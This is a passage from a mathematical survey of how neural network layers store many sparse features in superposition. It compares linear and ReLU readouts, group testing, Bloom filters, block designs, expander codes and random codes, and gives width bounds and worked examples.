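for every feature i and every f with at most k nonzero entries between −1 and 1. For a fixed error ε, order k² log F neurons are enough, and at least order

$$\frac{k^2}{\log k}\,\log\frac{F}{k}$$

are necessary. The two bounds nearly match. The number of features can still grow exponentially with N if k stays fixed.

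The upper bound comes from a random code in which each feature is read by projecting onto its own direction. If every overlap between two directions is below ε/k, then k active features produce interference below ε. The random signs described in the last section keep the overlaps this small with order $(k/\varepsilon)^2 \log F$ neurons.

For the lower bound, Garg and colleagues consider the matrix $M = V^\top W$, which has rank at most N and diagonal entries near 1. A theorem of Noga Alon gives a minimum rank for such matrices when all off-diagonal entries are small. If N is below this minimum, some pair of features must have cross-talk above ε/k.

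One interfering pair would do little harm, but the same argument applies to every group of F/(4k + 1) features, so each such group contains one. Turán's theorem, which limits how many connections a network can have without containing a large fully connected group, then implies that there are enough interfering pairs for some readout to receive cross-talk above ε/k from at least 2k other features. For at least k of these features, the cross-talk has the same sign. Activating k of them at value 1, and no other features, pushes the readout past ε even though its own feature is absent.

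Adding a bias and a ReLU does not remove this requirement. For the neuron's output to be positive exactly when the feature is active, its weighted sum must exceed a fixed threshold in exactly those cases. Garg and colleagues prove the same lower bound for such thresholds, even if features are only on or off. A ReLU therefore greatly reduces average error compared with a linear readout, as in the one-neuron example, but it does not substantially reduce the number of neurons needed in the worst case. Group testing has a similar quadratic requirement, although it uses a different decoder.

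### One set of active features at a time

*High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition* (Vompa, 2026) obtains a width of order k log F for a purely linear readout. This appears to contradict the lower bound of Garg and colleagues.

In Vompa's setting, someone first fixes the set of active features and then draws all F directions at random from the unit sphere. The feature values are at most 1 in size and do not depend on the directions. Each readout uses the feature's own direction. Its interference is a sum of at most k terms with random signs and a typical size of $1/\sqrt{N}$, so the total is typically no more than $\sqrt{k/N}$. The probability that it reaches ε is at most $2e^{-N\varepsilon^2/(2k)}$. Adding up this probability over all F readouts shows that, without noise, the chance of any error of size ε is at most η if

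$$N \;\geq\; \frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\,\ln\frac{2F}{\eta} .$$

For k = 20, F = 100,000, ε = ½ and a failure probability of 1 percent, this gives about 2,700 neurons.

Vompa's bound allows each set of active features to fail for a small share of random codes, while Garg and colleagues require a single code that never fails on any set. Covering all 4 × 10⁸¹ sets of 20 on-off features with one code multiplies the number of possible failures inside the formula's logarithm by that factor. This raises the logarithm from about 17 to about 205, and the width from about 2,700 to about 33,000. In general, the logarithm of the number of sets is about k log(F/k), which contributes the second factor of k.

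In simulations with 40,000 trials per setting, Vompa found that the bound was conservative, but that a Gaussian approximation closely matched the observed failure rate when failures were rare. These trials used random directions and random active sets. A trained network has one fixed code, so its failure rate is the share of active sets on which that code fails. If every set fails for at most 1 percent of random codes, then an average random code fails on at most 1 percent of sets. A trained code could do better if training separates the features that often occur together, or worse if it leaves them overlapping.

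### One ReLU step

Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the decoder $\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$, which Elhage and colleagues used in their trained networks. They treat features as on or off and require support recovery, meaning the decoder's output is positive for exactly the active features.

For the typical case, they assume that each feature is active independently with probability p = k/F, so that k is now the average number of active features. They choose the bias

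$$b_i = -\tfrac12\|w_i\|^2 - p\sum_{j\neq i}\langle w_i, w_j\rangle ,$$

which subtracts the average interference and puts the threshold halfway between absent and present. The decoder then fails only if the interference deviates from its average by at least half the feature's own signal. For a unit-norm tight frame with coherence μ, their theorem guarantees correct output with probability at least 1 − η if

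$$k \;\leq\; N\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(2F/\eta)} - \frac{\mu}{6}\right).$$

If μ is well below 1/log F, this allows k up to order N/log F. As in Vompa's bound, the required width is almost proportional to k.

Ivanitskiy and colleagues give an exact criterion for the worst case. An inactive feature gets its highest reading when the k features with the largest positive overlaps with it are active. An active feature gets its lowest reading when the k − 1 features with the most negative overlaps are also active. A suitable threshold exists exactly when the first reading is below the second. That is, for every feature i, the k largest positive overlaps with $w_i$ plus the absolute values of the k − 1 most negative ones must sum to less than $\|w_i\|^2$.

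Unlike the restricted isometry property, this condition can be checked by sorting each feature's overlaps. A researcher could therefore apply it directly to a trained network's weights if the features are roughly on or off and the next layer reads each one along its own direction.

In an equiangular tight frame every overlap has size μ, so the criterion becomes (2k − 1)μ < 1 for any feature with enough overlaps of both signs. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that such a feature always exists in a real frame with F > N + 1. The largest k with a worst-case guarantee is therefore exactly

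$$\left\lfloor \frac12 \left\lceil \sqrt{\frac{N(F-1)}{F-N}} \right\rceil \right\rfloor ,$$

or about $\sqrt{N}/2$ when F is much larger than N. For 50 directions in 25 dimensions, every overlap is 1/7 in size and the threshold is three active features. With four, an inactive feature can reach a reading of 4/7 while an active one drops to 4/7, and no threshold separates them. Even so, the paper shows an input with six active features that the decoder reads correctly with this code. Most sets do not line up their overlaps in the worst possible way.

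Random Gaussian codes have a weaker worst-case guarantee, which holds for k up to order $\sqrt{N/\log F}$, because some of their overlaps are much larger than average.

### Widths for 20 active features out of 100,000

Orders of growth show how the width changes with k and F, but they omit constants that can reverse a comparison at a particular size. For k = 20 and F = 100,000, the exact worst-case threshold for equiangular tight frames is about 1,500 neurons, although k² is only 400. Such a frame could not exist in 400 dimensions, because N dimensions allow at most N(N + 1)/2 equiangular directions, or 80,200 for N = 400. The typical-case theorem for the same decoder requires about 4,100 neurons for a 1 percent failure rate, even with the lowest possible coherence. The worst-case guarantee therefore requires fewer neurons than the typical-case theorem until the number of active features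 reaches about 50.

Constants matter even more for random codes. Proving the worst-case guarantee by keeping every overlap below ε/k, with ε = ½, requires about 74,000 neurons, which is little improvement on one neuron per feature. All these figures except the exact threshold are widths at which the code is proven to work, so smaller layers may also work in practice.

The table leaves out all constants and uses natural logarithms.

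| Decoder | Guarantee | Width | k = 20, F = 100,000 | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited search | Exact values, every set | 2k | 40 | No noise; every 2k directions independent |
| Basis pursuit | Exact values, every set | k log(F/k) | 170 | Restricted isometry, which random codes have |
| One linear map | Error below ε, every set | At least (k²/log k) log(F/k); k² log F is enough | 1,140 to 4,600 | Values between −1 and 1; fixed ε |
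| One linear map with a threshold or ReLU | Correct active set, every set | At least (k²/log k) log(F/k); k² log F is enough | 1,140 to 4,600 | On-off features |
| Inner products with the feature directions | Error below ε, any one fixed set with high probability | k log F | 230 | Random directions, independent of the values |
| ReLU(WᵀWf + b) | Correct active set, most sets | k log F | 230 | On-off features; tight frame with low coherence |
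| ReLU(WᵀWf + b) | Correct active set, every set | k² | 400 | On-off features; real equiangular tight frame |
| ReLU(WᵀWf + b) | Correct active set, every set | k² log F | 4,600 | On-off features; random Gaussian code |

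## Group testing and neurons that fire or stay silent

The decoders in the last section work from sums of feature values. A pooled blood test gives much less information, because it shows only whether at least one sample in the pool is infected. In the corresponding neural network layer, each neuron either fires or stays silent.

Dorfman's scheme has a second round, in which the laboratory tests every man in a positive pool separately. If 10 of 1,000 men are infected and each pool holds 10 samples, the first round takes 100 tests. At most 10 pools are positive, so the second round takes at most another 100. Aldridge and colleagues show that the general maximum is $2\sqrt{Fk}$ tests for k infected men among F. A network layer has no second round, so each feature has to belong to several overlapping pools from the start.

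In the network version, a neuron fires if any of its features is active, so the set of firing neurons is the union of the active features' codewords. An active feature can turn neurons on but never off, and a neuron's output is the same whether one or ten of its features are active.

### The cover decoder

The cover decoder marks a feature as active when all the neurons in its codeword fire. It never misses an active feature, because an active feature switches on every neuron in its codeword. It wrongly marks an inactive feature as active when the codewords of the active features together cover that feature's codeword.

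*Group Testing with Error Correction* gives an example with ten items and six tests. In network terms, feature 3 uses neurons A and F, feature 7 uses D and E, and feature 8 uses A, E and F. If features 3 and 7 are active, neurons A, D, E and F fire, and the cover decoder also reports feature 8. Features 7 and 8 together make the same four neurons fire, so no decoder could distinguish the two pairs from the firing pattern alone.

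The decoder can also cause errors. All ten codewords in this example are different, so a lookup table could identify any single active feature. But when only feature 8 is active, the cover decoder also reports feature 3, because both of feature 3's neurons are among the three that fire.

A code is k-separable if different sets of k active features always produce different firing patterns. It is k-disjunct if no k codewords together cover another codeword. William Kautz and Richard Singleton studied both kinds in 1964 and called them superimposed codes. The cover decoder is right for every set of up to k active features exactly when the code is k-disjunct. If the codewords are distinct and of equal size, none can contain another, so a single active feature never causes a false report.

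Ordinary ReLU neurons can carry out both the encoding and the decoding if they signal silence instead of firing. Let $S_i$ be the codeword of feature i, and let all features be on or off. The neuron

$$y_t = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \sum_{i:\, t \in S_i} f_i\Big)$$

has output 1 when none of its features is active and 0 otherwise. A neuron in the next layer can then compute

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(1 - \sum_{t \in S_i} y_t\Big),$$

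which is 1 exactly when no neuron in the codeword signals silence. Group testing therefore needs nothing that a two-layer network lacks, although a trained network may not choose these weights.

### The width needed for every active set

A short argument shows why the width of a disjunct code has to grow with k². Suppose a feature uses at most k neurons and shares each of them with some other feature. Picking one such feature for each neuron gives at most k codewords that together cover the original feature's codeword, so the code is not k-disjunct. Every feature in a k-disjunct code must therefore have a neuron to itself or use at least k + 1 neurons.

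If every feature has a neuron to itself, N is at least F. Otherwise, remove a feature that uses at least k + 1 neurons, together with those neurons. The rest of the code must still be (k − 1)-disjunct. If k − 1 codewords covered another one there, adding the removed codeword would give k that cover it in the full code. Repeating this step gives

$$N \;\geq\; \min\Big\{\tfrac12 (k+1)(k+2),\; F\Big\}.$$

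Aldridge and colleagues report that this bound goes back to Bassalygo. With 100,000 features, the bound reaches 100,000 neurons at 446 active features. With that many active features or more, no code with a worst-case guarantee can use fewer neurons than features.

A random code gives an upper bound. Put each feature on each neuron with probability 1/(k + 1). For a given inactive feature and k active ones, a neuron rules out the inactive feature if it serves that feature and none of the active ones. This has a probability of about 1/(e(k + 1)), so the chance that no neuron does it falls exponentially with N. Adding up this chance over all choices of the k + 1 features shows that a k-disjunct code exists with N of about

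$$e(k+1)\,\ln\!\left[(k+1)\binom{F}{k+1}\right],$$

which is of order k² log F. For k = 20 and F = 100,000, this comes to about 11,000 neurons. Bassalygo's bound requires only 231, and a later improvement raises this to 381. When F is large and k grows more slowly than $\sqrt{F}$, stronger lower bounds of order k² log F / log k leave a gap of only a factor log k.

### Comparison with a linear readout

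These bounds have nearly the same form as those Garg and colleagues proved for a single linear readout. One construction gives both guarantees. Suppose every feature uses w neurons and any two codewords share fewer than w/k neurons. Then k active codewords cover fewer than w neurons of any other codeword, so the code is k-disjunct. Scaled to length one, the same codewords are directions with inner products below 1/k. If any two codewords share fewer than εw/k neurons, the inner products fall below ε/k, which is small enough for a linear readout with error below ε.

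Basis pursuit avoids the quadratic width when the activations are sums, but a better decoder hardly helps in group testing. According to Aldridge and colleagues, Chen and Hwang proved that any 2k-separable code becomes k-disjunct after adding at most one test. So even an exhaustive search of the possible active sets needs a nearly quadratic width, because the OR discards the information that would distinguish some of them.

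### Bloom filters and the width for most active sets

Most active sets require far fewer neurons. The calculation is the same as for a Bloom filter, a data structure that quickly checks whether an item belongs to a stored set. To store an item, a computer sets w positions in an array of N bits to 1. It reports an item as present if all w of that item's positions are 1. The stored items correspond to the active features, and the bits correspond to the neurons.

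Suppose each codeword consists of w randomly chosen neurons. One active feature leaves a given neuron silent with probability 1 − w/N, so k active features leave it silent with probability

$$q = \left(1 - \frac{w}{N}\right)^k \approx e^{-kw/N}.$$

An inactive feature becomes a false positive if all w of its neurons fire, which has probability of about

$$\left(1 - e^{-kw/N}\right)^w .$$

A larger w gives each inactive feature more chances to include a silent neuron, but it also leaves fewer neurons silent. To find the best compromise, substitute $w = -(N/k)\ln q$. The logarithm of the false-positive rate is then $-(N/k)\,\ln q\,\ln(1-q)$. Swapping q and 1 − q leaves the product of logarithms unchanged, and the product is largest at q = ½. The best codeword size is therefore

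$$w = \frac{N}{k}\ln 2 \approx 0.69\,\frac{N}{k},$$

at which half the neurons fire. The false-positive rate is then $2^{-w}$, or about $0.62^{N/k}$.

With F features in total, the expected number of false positives falls below one when N exceeds $k \ln F/(\ln 2)^2$, or about 2.1 k ln F. For k = 20 and F = 100,000, that is about 480 neurons. With 700 neurons and w = 24, an inactive feature has a false-positive rate of about 7 in 100 million, and fewer than 1 percent of inputs produce any false positives. Vompa's theorem for a linear readout required about 2,700 neurons for the same k and F, though that bound is conservative and also covers graded values.

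In this code of 700 neurons, each neuron responds to about 3,400 features on average and fires on half of all inputs. A single neuron would look extremely polysemantic if examined alone, yet the layer as a whole identifies the active features almost without error.

Errors increase sharply when more features are active than the code allows for. In the same layer, 30 active features produce about three false ones on average, and 40 produce more than 100. By comparison, doubling the number of active features raises the typical noise in a linear readout by only about 40 percent. So if a trained layer worked like a Bloom filter, its errors should rise abruptly on inputs with unusually many active features, and every error should be an inactive feature read as active.

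Making all codewords the same size also reduces the number of neurons needed. If independent coin flips decide which neurons a feature uses, some codewords turn out too small. Aldridge and colleagues show that this raises the required width from about 2.1 k ln F to 2.7 k ln F, even with the best choice of probability.

The cover decoder uses only the silent neurons, while the definite defectives decoder also uses the firing ones. Once the silent neurons have ruled out most features, some firing neurons have only one candidate left, which must be active. This decoder reports only such features, so it never adds a false one but may miss an active one. It needs about 2.1 k ln(F/k) neurons when k is at most $\sqrt{F}$, or roughly 350 in the example. No decoder can reliably recover the active set with fewer than about 270 neurons, because there would be fewer possible firing patterns than active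 sets.

### Faulty neurons

The cover decoder rules out a feature if even one of its neurons is silent, so it can easily miss active features when they sometimes fail to switch on a neuron. If each neuron that should fire has a 5 percent chance of staying silent, all 24 neurons in a codeword fire together only 29 percent of the time, so the decoder misses 71 percent of active features. Neurons that fire when they should not are less harmful, since they only make false positives somewhat more likely.

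A better rule allows a few silent neurons. An active feature should have about 5 percent of its neurons silent and an inactive one about half, so the decoder can use a threshold between the two. In the ReLU version this requires only a larger bias. But separating the two counts reliably requires longer codewords, and longer codewords require a wider layer to keep half the neurons silent. If the example is doubled to 1,400 neurons and w = 48, and up to eight silent neurons are allowed, the decoder misses an active feature on about 1 percent of inputs and adds a false one on about 4 percent.

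A similar argument gives a worst-case guarantee against e faulty neurons. Suppose any k active codewords leave at least 2e + 1 neurons of every other codeword uncovered. After e faults, an active feature has at most e silent neurons, while an inactive one still has at least e + 1, so counting silent neurons identifies every feature correctly. If any two codewords share at most λ neurons, w − kλ ≥ 2e + 1 is sufficient, so tolerating each additional fault takes two more neurons per codeword at the same overlap.

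*Group Testing with Error Correction* describes fault tolerance in terms of the distance between firing patterns. If every two patterns the code can produce differ in at least d neurons, choosing the nearest valid pattern corrects up to (d − 1)/2 faults, rounded down. Giving each feature its own neuron works for any number of active features but has d = 1, so a single fault turns one valid pattern into another and goes undetected.

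Fault tolerance also falls as the number of active features grows. One code in *Group Testing with Error Correction*, based on a finite geometry, has 56 items and 49 tests. It corrects three faulty tests when at most one item is defective, but only one faulty test when up to five items are defective. With up to six defective items, it can detect a single fault but not correct it. There are then 36.7 million valid patterns, and finding the nearest one is computationally hard in general. The counting rule is much closer to what a network layer could compute, because it requires only one weighted sum per feature.

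### Graded values and neurons that add

The OR model discards how strongly each feature is active. Aldridge and colleagues describe a partial remedy called tropical group testing, in which each test shows the level of its most strongly defective item. The matching decoder assigns each item the weakest level among its tests. With the coin-flip code, this decoder takes asymptotically the same number of tests as the ordinary cover decoder, about 2.7 k ln F.

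For neurons that add their inputs, a similar rule estimates a feature's value as the smallest activation in its codeword. Suppose all weights are 0 or 1 and all feature values are nonnegative. Each neuron in the codeword then has an activation equal to the feature's value plus the values of any other active features that share the neuron. The smallest activation is never below the true value, and it is exact if at least one neuron in the codeword is shared with no other active feature. The Bloom filter calculation therefore applies here too, and the layer of 700 neurons recovers graded values on nearly all inputs. However, taking a minimum over 24 neurons requires more than a single ReLU step, and the rule fails if features or weights can be negative.

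Adding can also reduce the width for on-off features. In quantitative group testing, each test gives the number of defective items in the pool. If k grows as a fixed power of F between 0 and 1, the best nonadaptive schemes need about

$$\frac{2k}{\ln k}\,\ln\frac{F}{k}$$

tests to find the defective items with high probability. This limiting formula gives about 114 for the running example, less than half the minimum for yes-or-no tests. The saving is possible because a count carries more information than a yes or no. But the counts in a nonadaptive scheme typically vary only within a range of order $\sqrt{k}$, so each carries at most about ½ log₂ k bits. Noise can remove the advantage, and Aldridge and colleagues report that exact recovery from noisy counts typically needs a number of tests that grows faster with problem size.

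Threshold group testing is a closer model of a neuron with a negative bias. In one version, a test is positive if the proportion of defective items in the pool is high enough, negative if it is low enough, and random in between. A silent neuron may therefore still have an active feature that didn't reach the threshold, so the cover decoder is no longer guaranteed to find every active feature.

Negative weights cause the same problem. The closest model in group testing includes inhibitors, items that make every test they enter negative, even when it contains a defective item. A feature in a network, however, can excite one neuron and inhibit another, and a negative weight may only partly cancel the other inputs. Compressed sensing handles such weights easily, so it is the better model for layers where positive and negative contributions largely cancel. Group testing fits best where features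 are nearly on or off and the weights mostly have the same sign.

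## Combinatorial designs and the case for regular codes

The cover decoder fails when several active codewords together contain all the neurons of another. Combinatorial designs make this harder by controlling how many neurons any two codewords share.

### Designs, Steiner systems and packings

A block design on N neurons is a family of F codewords with three properties. Every codeword has w neurons, every neuron belongs to r codewords, and every pair of neurons occurs together in λ codewords. These numbers satisfy

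$$Fw = Nr, \qquad r(w-1) = \lambda(N-1).$$

Both sides of the first identity count the pairs made up of a codeword and a neuron in it. For the second, any given neuron belongs to r codewords, which together have r(w − 1) places for other neurons. Each of the N − 1 other neurons fills λ of those places, so r(w − 1) = λ(N − 1).

A Steiner system is a block design with λ = 1, so each pair of neurons occurs together in exactly one codeword. Any two codewords therefore share at most one neuron. The identities give r = (N − 1)/(w − 1) and F = N(N − 1)/(w(w − 1)), and both must be whole numbers. For 50 neurons, the only systems that meet this condition are two trivial ones, one whose codewords are all the pairs of neurons and one with a single codeword containing all 50.

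A system can exist only if the formulas for r and F give whole numbers, but this is not always enough. With N = 36 and w = 6, the formulas give r = 7 and F = 42, but no such system exists, because it would provide a solution to Euler's problem of the 36 officers, which has none. *Steiner equiangular tight frames* (Fickus, Mixon and Tremain, 2010) reports that for each fixed w, the whole-number conditions are sufficient once N is large enough, which for w = 6 means above 801.

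A packing requires only that each pair of neurons occur in at most one codeword. It keeps the limit on overlap without the strict conditions on size, so it is the more realistic model of a network layer.

### Twelve features on nine neurons

The affine plane of order 3 is a Steiner system small enough to write out. Its points are nine neurons, numbered 1 to 9 row by row in a three-by-three square. Its codewords are the rows, columns and diagonals of the square, including diagonals that wrap around from one side to the other.

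| Rows | Columns | Falling diagonals | Rising diagonals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 1, 4, 7 | 1, 5, 9 | 1, 6, 8 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 6, 7 | 2, 4, 9 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 3, 6, 9 | 3, 4, 8 | 3, 5, 7 |

This gives 12 features with three neurons each, and every neuron belongs to four codewords. Two codewords from the same column of the table share no neurons, and any other two share exactly one.

Two active features can therefore make at most two of a third feature's three neurons fire. At least one of its neurons stays silent, which rules that feature out, so the cover decoder identifies any two active features.

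With three active features the guarantee fails. If 1-2-3, 4-5-6 and 1-4-7 are active, only neurons 8 and 9 stay silent, so the decoder also falsely reports 2-6-7 and 3-5-7. If the three rows are active, every neuron fires and the decoder reports all 12 features. Of the 220 possible sets of three features, 148 cause at least one false report.

The gain over one neuron per feature is small here, since nine neurons could carry nine features with no limit on how many are active. The gain grows with layer size. *Group Testing with Error Correction* lists a three-dimensional version with 117 features on 27 neurons. Each codeword still has three neurons, and the decoder still identifies any two active features.

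### Overlap and the number of active features

The same argument gives a rule for any code whose codewords have w neurons and share at most t with one another. Since k active codewords contain at most kt neurons of any other codeword, the code is disjunct for

$$k = \left\lfloor \frac{w-1}{t} \right\rfloor$$

active features. For the affine plane of order 3, w = 3 and t = 1 give k = 2, which is exact. In general the rule is sufficient but not necessary, because no set of other features can cover a codeword that has one neuron to itself.

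Longer codewords allow more active features at the same overlap, but fewer of them fit into the layer.

### How many codewords fit on 50 neurons

Suppose no two codewords share more than one neuron, and take a neuron that belongs to r of them. Each of these codewords has w − 1 other neurons, and all of those must be different. Hence r(w − 1) ≤ N − 1. Adding up the memberships of all N neurons gives

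$$F \;\leq\; \left\lfloor \frac{N}{w} \left\lfloor \frac{N-1}{w-1} \right\rfloor \right\rfloor .$$

This is a special case of the Johnson bound. *Improved Linear Programming Bounds on Sizes of Constant-Weight Codes* (2011) gives the general form, which bounds the number of codewords of w neurons chosen from N, using the maximum number of codewords of w − 1 neurons chosen from N − 1. The limits for 50 neurons are as follows.

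| Neurons per codeword | Most codewords per neuron | Most features | Active features guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 24 | 400 | 2 |
| 4 | 16 | 200 | 3 |
| 5 | 12 | 120 | 4 |
| 6 | 9 | 75 | 5 |
| 7 | 8 | 57 | 6 |
| 8 | 7 | 43 | 7 |

With eight neurons per codeword, the layer would hold fewer features than it has neurons. This overlap limit allows at most five neurons per codeword if the layer is to hold 100 features.

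A code of that size exists. With the neurons numbered 0 to 49 around a circle, it can be built from the codewords {0, 1, 4, 11, 38} and {0, 2, 8, 17, 22}. Shifting each one around the circle, one step at a time, gives 50 codewords from each. The 20 pairs of neurons within the two starting codewords all lie at different distances around the circle, and none is at distance 25, so no pair of neurons occurs in two codewords. The resulting code has 100 features, ten per neuron, and the cover decoder identifies any four active features.

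The guarantee does not require equal loads, though. A Steiner system on 45 neurons has 99 codewords of length five, and the five unused neurons can form the hundredth. This code also identifies any four active features, but 45 of its neurons code for 11 features each and the other five code for only one each.

For larger overlaps, the best codes are often unknown. *Thirteen Improved Binary Constant-Weight Codes with Explicit Cyclic Orbit Certificates* (2026) reports new codes found by computer search and describes them using shifts similar to those above. The Johnson bound is not always attainable. For codewords of length five on 29 neurons with overlaps of at most two, the bound is 365 codewords, but a standard table lists an upper limit of 364.

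### Equal loads reduce overlap

A neuron that serves $r_t$ features creates $r_t(r_t - 1)/2$ pairs of codewords that share it. The loads $r_t$ add up to Fw, and with a fixed sum the number of shared pairs is smallest when all loads are equal. Two codewords then share on average

$$\frac{w(r-1)}{F-1}$$

neurons. For 100 features on 50 neurons with w = 5, this is 0.45. If half the neurons served 15 features and the other half five, it would be 0.58. The largest overlap is at least the average, so equal loads give the lowest possible floor for the worst case, although a particular code may not reach it.

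Squared overlaps lead to the full definition of a design. Let $S_i$ be the codeword of feature i, and let $\lambda_{st}$ be the number of codewords that contain both neuron s and neuron t. Then

$$\sum_{i,j} |S_i \cap S_j|^2 \;=\; \sum_t r_t^2 + \sum_{s \neq t} \lambda_{st}^2 .$$

The sum of the $\lambda_{st}$ is fixed at Fw(w − 1), so the right side is smallest when all loads are equal and all pairs of neurons occur equally often. These are the conditions for a block design. When there are too few codewords to use every pair once, a packing with equal loads gives the minimum. The irregular code on 45 + 5 neurons has 10 percent more squared overlap between different features than the cyclic code, although both have the same worst-case guarantee.

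### Equal codeword lengths in group testing

Group testing gives a separate reason to make codewords nearly equal in length. Coin-flip codes need extra neurons because some of their codewords are too short. Johnson, Aldridge and Scarlett (2016), in *Performance of Group Testing Algorithms With Near-Constant Tests-per-Item*, proved that with either the cover decoder or the definite defectives decoder, codes with nearly equal lengths need 23 percent fewer tests than coin-flip codes. These codes also did better in simulations with 500 and 2,000 items.

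The effect on errors can be much larger. In the earlier example of a layer with 700 neurons and 100,000 features, 20 of them active, codewords of exactly 24 neurons give about 0.007 false features per input. Choosing each codeword's neurons by coin flips, so that codewords average 24 neurons, raises this to about 0.6. Using the best probability for the coin flips only halves the higher number.

In *Information-theoretic and algorithmic thresholds for group testing*, Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues (2019) show that when k grows faster than the cube root of F, coin flips are worse even if both codes have the best possible decoder. They attribute this stronger result to the same short codewords.

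This evidence gives no reason for neurons to have equal loads. Johnson and colleagues cite work by Chan and others in which fixing the number of items per test instead gave no improvement over coin flips. A code can still have both kinds of regularity. In one construction that Aldridge and colleagues describe, the 50 neurons would form five groups of ten, and each group would divide the 100 features at random, ten to a neuron. Every feature then has five neurons and every neuron has ten features, but two features can share several neurons.

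### Expander codes

Sparse recovery leads to regular codewords by a different route. Binary codes with few neurons per feature cannot have the restricted isometry property unless N is of order k², so the standard proof for basis pursuit does not apply to codes with smaller N. Berinde, Gilbert and colleagues found a replacement proof in *Combining geometry and combinatorics* (2008).

They use expanders. A code whose codewords contain w neurons each is an expander for k features, with loss ε, if any j ≤ k codewords together contain at least (1 − ε)wj different neurons. In the 12-feature code, any two codewords together contain at least five different neurons out of a possible six, so ε = 1/6 for k = 2.

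For an expander, the sum of absolute activations nearly determines the sum of absolute feature values:

$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,w \sum_i |f_i| \;\leq\; \sum_t |h_t| \;\leq\; w \sum_i |f_i|$$

whenever at most k features are active. The upper bound is the triangle inequality. For the lower bound, add the features in order of strength, from strongest to weakest. Expansion ensures that at most a share ε of the total lands on neurons that stronger features already use. Each such contribution can cancel no more than its own size, so the loss is at most 2ε.

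If the code is an expander for 2k features with ε < 1/6, basis pursuit exactly recovers every input with at most k active features. Random codes with only order log(F/k) neurons per feature achieve this with N of order k log(F/k), which matches the width that dense random codes need up to a constant. In tests with 200 features and eight neurons per feature, Berinde and colleagues found that the recovery limits agreed with the theory for dense Gaussian codes.

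The inequality requires all codewords to contain nearly the same number of neurons, because when a single feature is active at value 1, the sum of activations equals the number of neurons in its codeword. As in group testing, the condition does not require neurons to have equal loads.

A code can also expand more than a limit on pairwise overlap guarantees. If any two codewords share at most t neurons, k codewords together contain at least kw − tk(k − 1)/2 distinct neurons. To keep ε small by this argument, w must grow in proportion to k. A random expander keeps ε small with a w that hardly depends on k, because its occasional large overlaps rarely occur together in the same small group of features.

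### Adding signs to a design

None of the binary codes above reaches the Welch bound. A code that reaches it must be a tight frame, so any two rows of W must be orthogonal. If no weight is negative, two rows are orthogonal only when no feature uses both neurons. Every feature would then use a single neuron, and with more features than neurons, some features would have the same direction.

For 100 features on 50 neurons, binary codewords that all use the same number of neurons have a coherence of at least 0.2, twice the Welch bound. The cyclic code attains this value because each codeword uses five neurons and any two share at most one. With six to nine neurons per feature, a coherence below 0.2 would require overlaps of at most one, which the Johnson bound rules out. With ten neurons, overlaps of at most one are also impossible, and overlaps of two give 0.2. With more than ten, even the average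 overlap exceeds 0.2 of the neurons in a codeword.

Even small negative weights help. Subtracting 1/6 from every weight of the 12-feature code leaves 5/6 on each codeword and −1/6 elsewhere. Scaled to length one, the resulting directions form a tight frame, so their total squared overlap is the minimum for 12 directions in nine dimensions. Features that shared one neuron now overlap by 1/9 instead of 1/3, while features that shared none overlap by −1/3. Because the overlaps are unequal, the largest in absolute value still exceeds the Welch bound of 0.17.

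Fickus and colleagues reach the bound exactly by combining a Steiner system with sign patterns. In their construction, each block of the system becomes a neuron and each point becomes a group of features. The smallest real example starts from four points and all six pairs of them, which gives six neurons. Each point lies in three pairs, so its features use those three neurons. There are four features per point, with the sign patterns

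$$(+,+,+),\quad (-,+,-),\quad (+,-,-),\quad (-,-,+).$$

Any two patterns agree in one place and differ in two, so two features from the same group overlap by −1/3 when scaled to length one. Features from different groups share one neuron and overlap by 1/3 or −1/3. The code has 16 features on six neurons, and the Welch bound for that size is 1/3.

In general, if each point lies in r blocks, the construction makes r + 1 features per point. Each feature uses r neurons, and every overlap has size 1/r. The signs come from a Hadamard matrix, a square matrix of ones and minus ones with orthogonal rows, so the construction gives a real code only if a Hadamard matrix of size r + 1 exists. Among the eight infinite families of Steiner systems in the paper, only six sizes with at most 100 neurons give real codes. The code closest to 50 neurons has 35 neurons and 120 features.

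These frames are still regular, with equal codeword lengths and equal loads, but they would be useless for group testing. All features in a group use the same neurons and differ only in their signs, so an OR cannot distinguish them. The frames also have a weakness for sums, because the r + 1 directions in a group span only r dimensions and are therefore linearly dependent. Fickus and colleagues conclude that Steiner frames cannot have the restricted isometry property beyond about $\sqrt{N}$ active features when F is at least 2N. The pessimistic limit from coherence is therefore close to the actual limit for these codes.

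### The case for random codes

Random codes with equal codeword lengths are often nearly as good as exact designs, and sometimes as good as any code can be. The arguments for regularity therefore do not show that training should find an exact design.

Group testing has the clearest result of this kind. *Optimal group testing* (Coja-Oghlan, Gebhard and colleagues, 2019) proves a lower bound on the number of tests that holds for every nonadaptive design when k is a fixed power of F and the decoder may fail on rare inputs. A random code with equal codeword lengths matches this bound asymptotically, so a combinatorial design cannot asymptotically reduce the number of tests further, though it could make decoding faster. When k is at least $\sqrt{F}$, even the simple definite defectives decoder reaches the bound with such a random code. For smaller k, a partly structured code allows fast decoding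 with up to about 30 percent fewer tests than that decoder needs, but the code is built from a chain of random blocks, not a combinatorial design.

With linear readouts, too, block designs can improve only a little on random codes. Every feature in a block design has the same leverage, so the code reaches the rank-trace floor exactly with the best linear readout, but the random codes in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* also came close to that floor. Structure helps more with worst-case guarantees. Even there, in Ivanitskiy and colleagues' results for a single ReLU step, the guarantee for random codes covers fewer active features by only a factor of order $\sqrt{\log F}$.

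In small layers, however, an exact packing can be clearly better. If 100 features each use five random neurons out of 50, about 355 of the 4,950 pairs of codewords share two or more neurons. With two active features, the cover decoder reports a false feature on about 1 percent of inputs. With four, it reports about 0.3 false features per input, compared with none for the cyclic code. How much a packing helps therefore depends on how often several features are active and how heavily the loss penalizes occasional large errors.

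A trained code could fall anywhere between the two. With random codewords of length five, the neurons in this example would mostly have loads between 4 and 16 features, with a standard deviation of three, whereas a regular code would give every neuron ten. Equal loads alone would not indicate a packing, which requires that no two features share more than one neuron.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, tested these properties separately and together in a network of this size, where training had produced a nearly biregular code. They replaced the trained code with designed ones. Relative to a random code, equalizing the loads lowered the loss by 12 percent, rearranging the code to reduce overlaps lowered it by 28 percent, and doing both lowered it by 41 percent.

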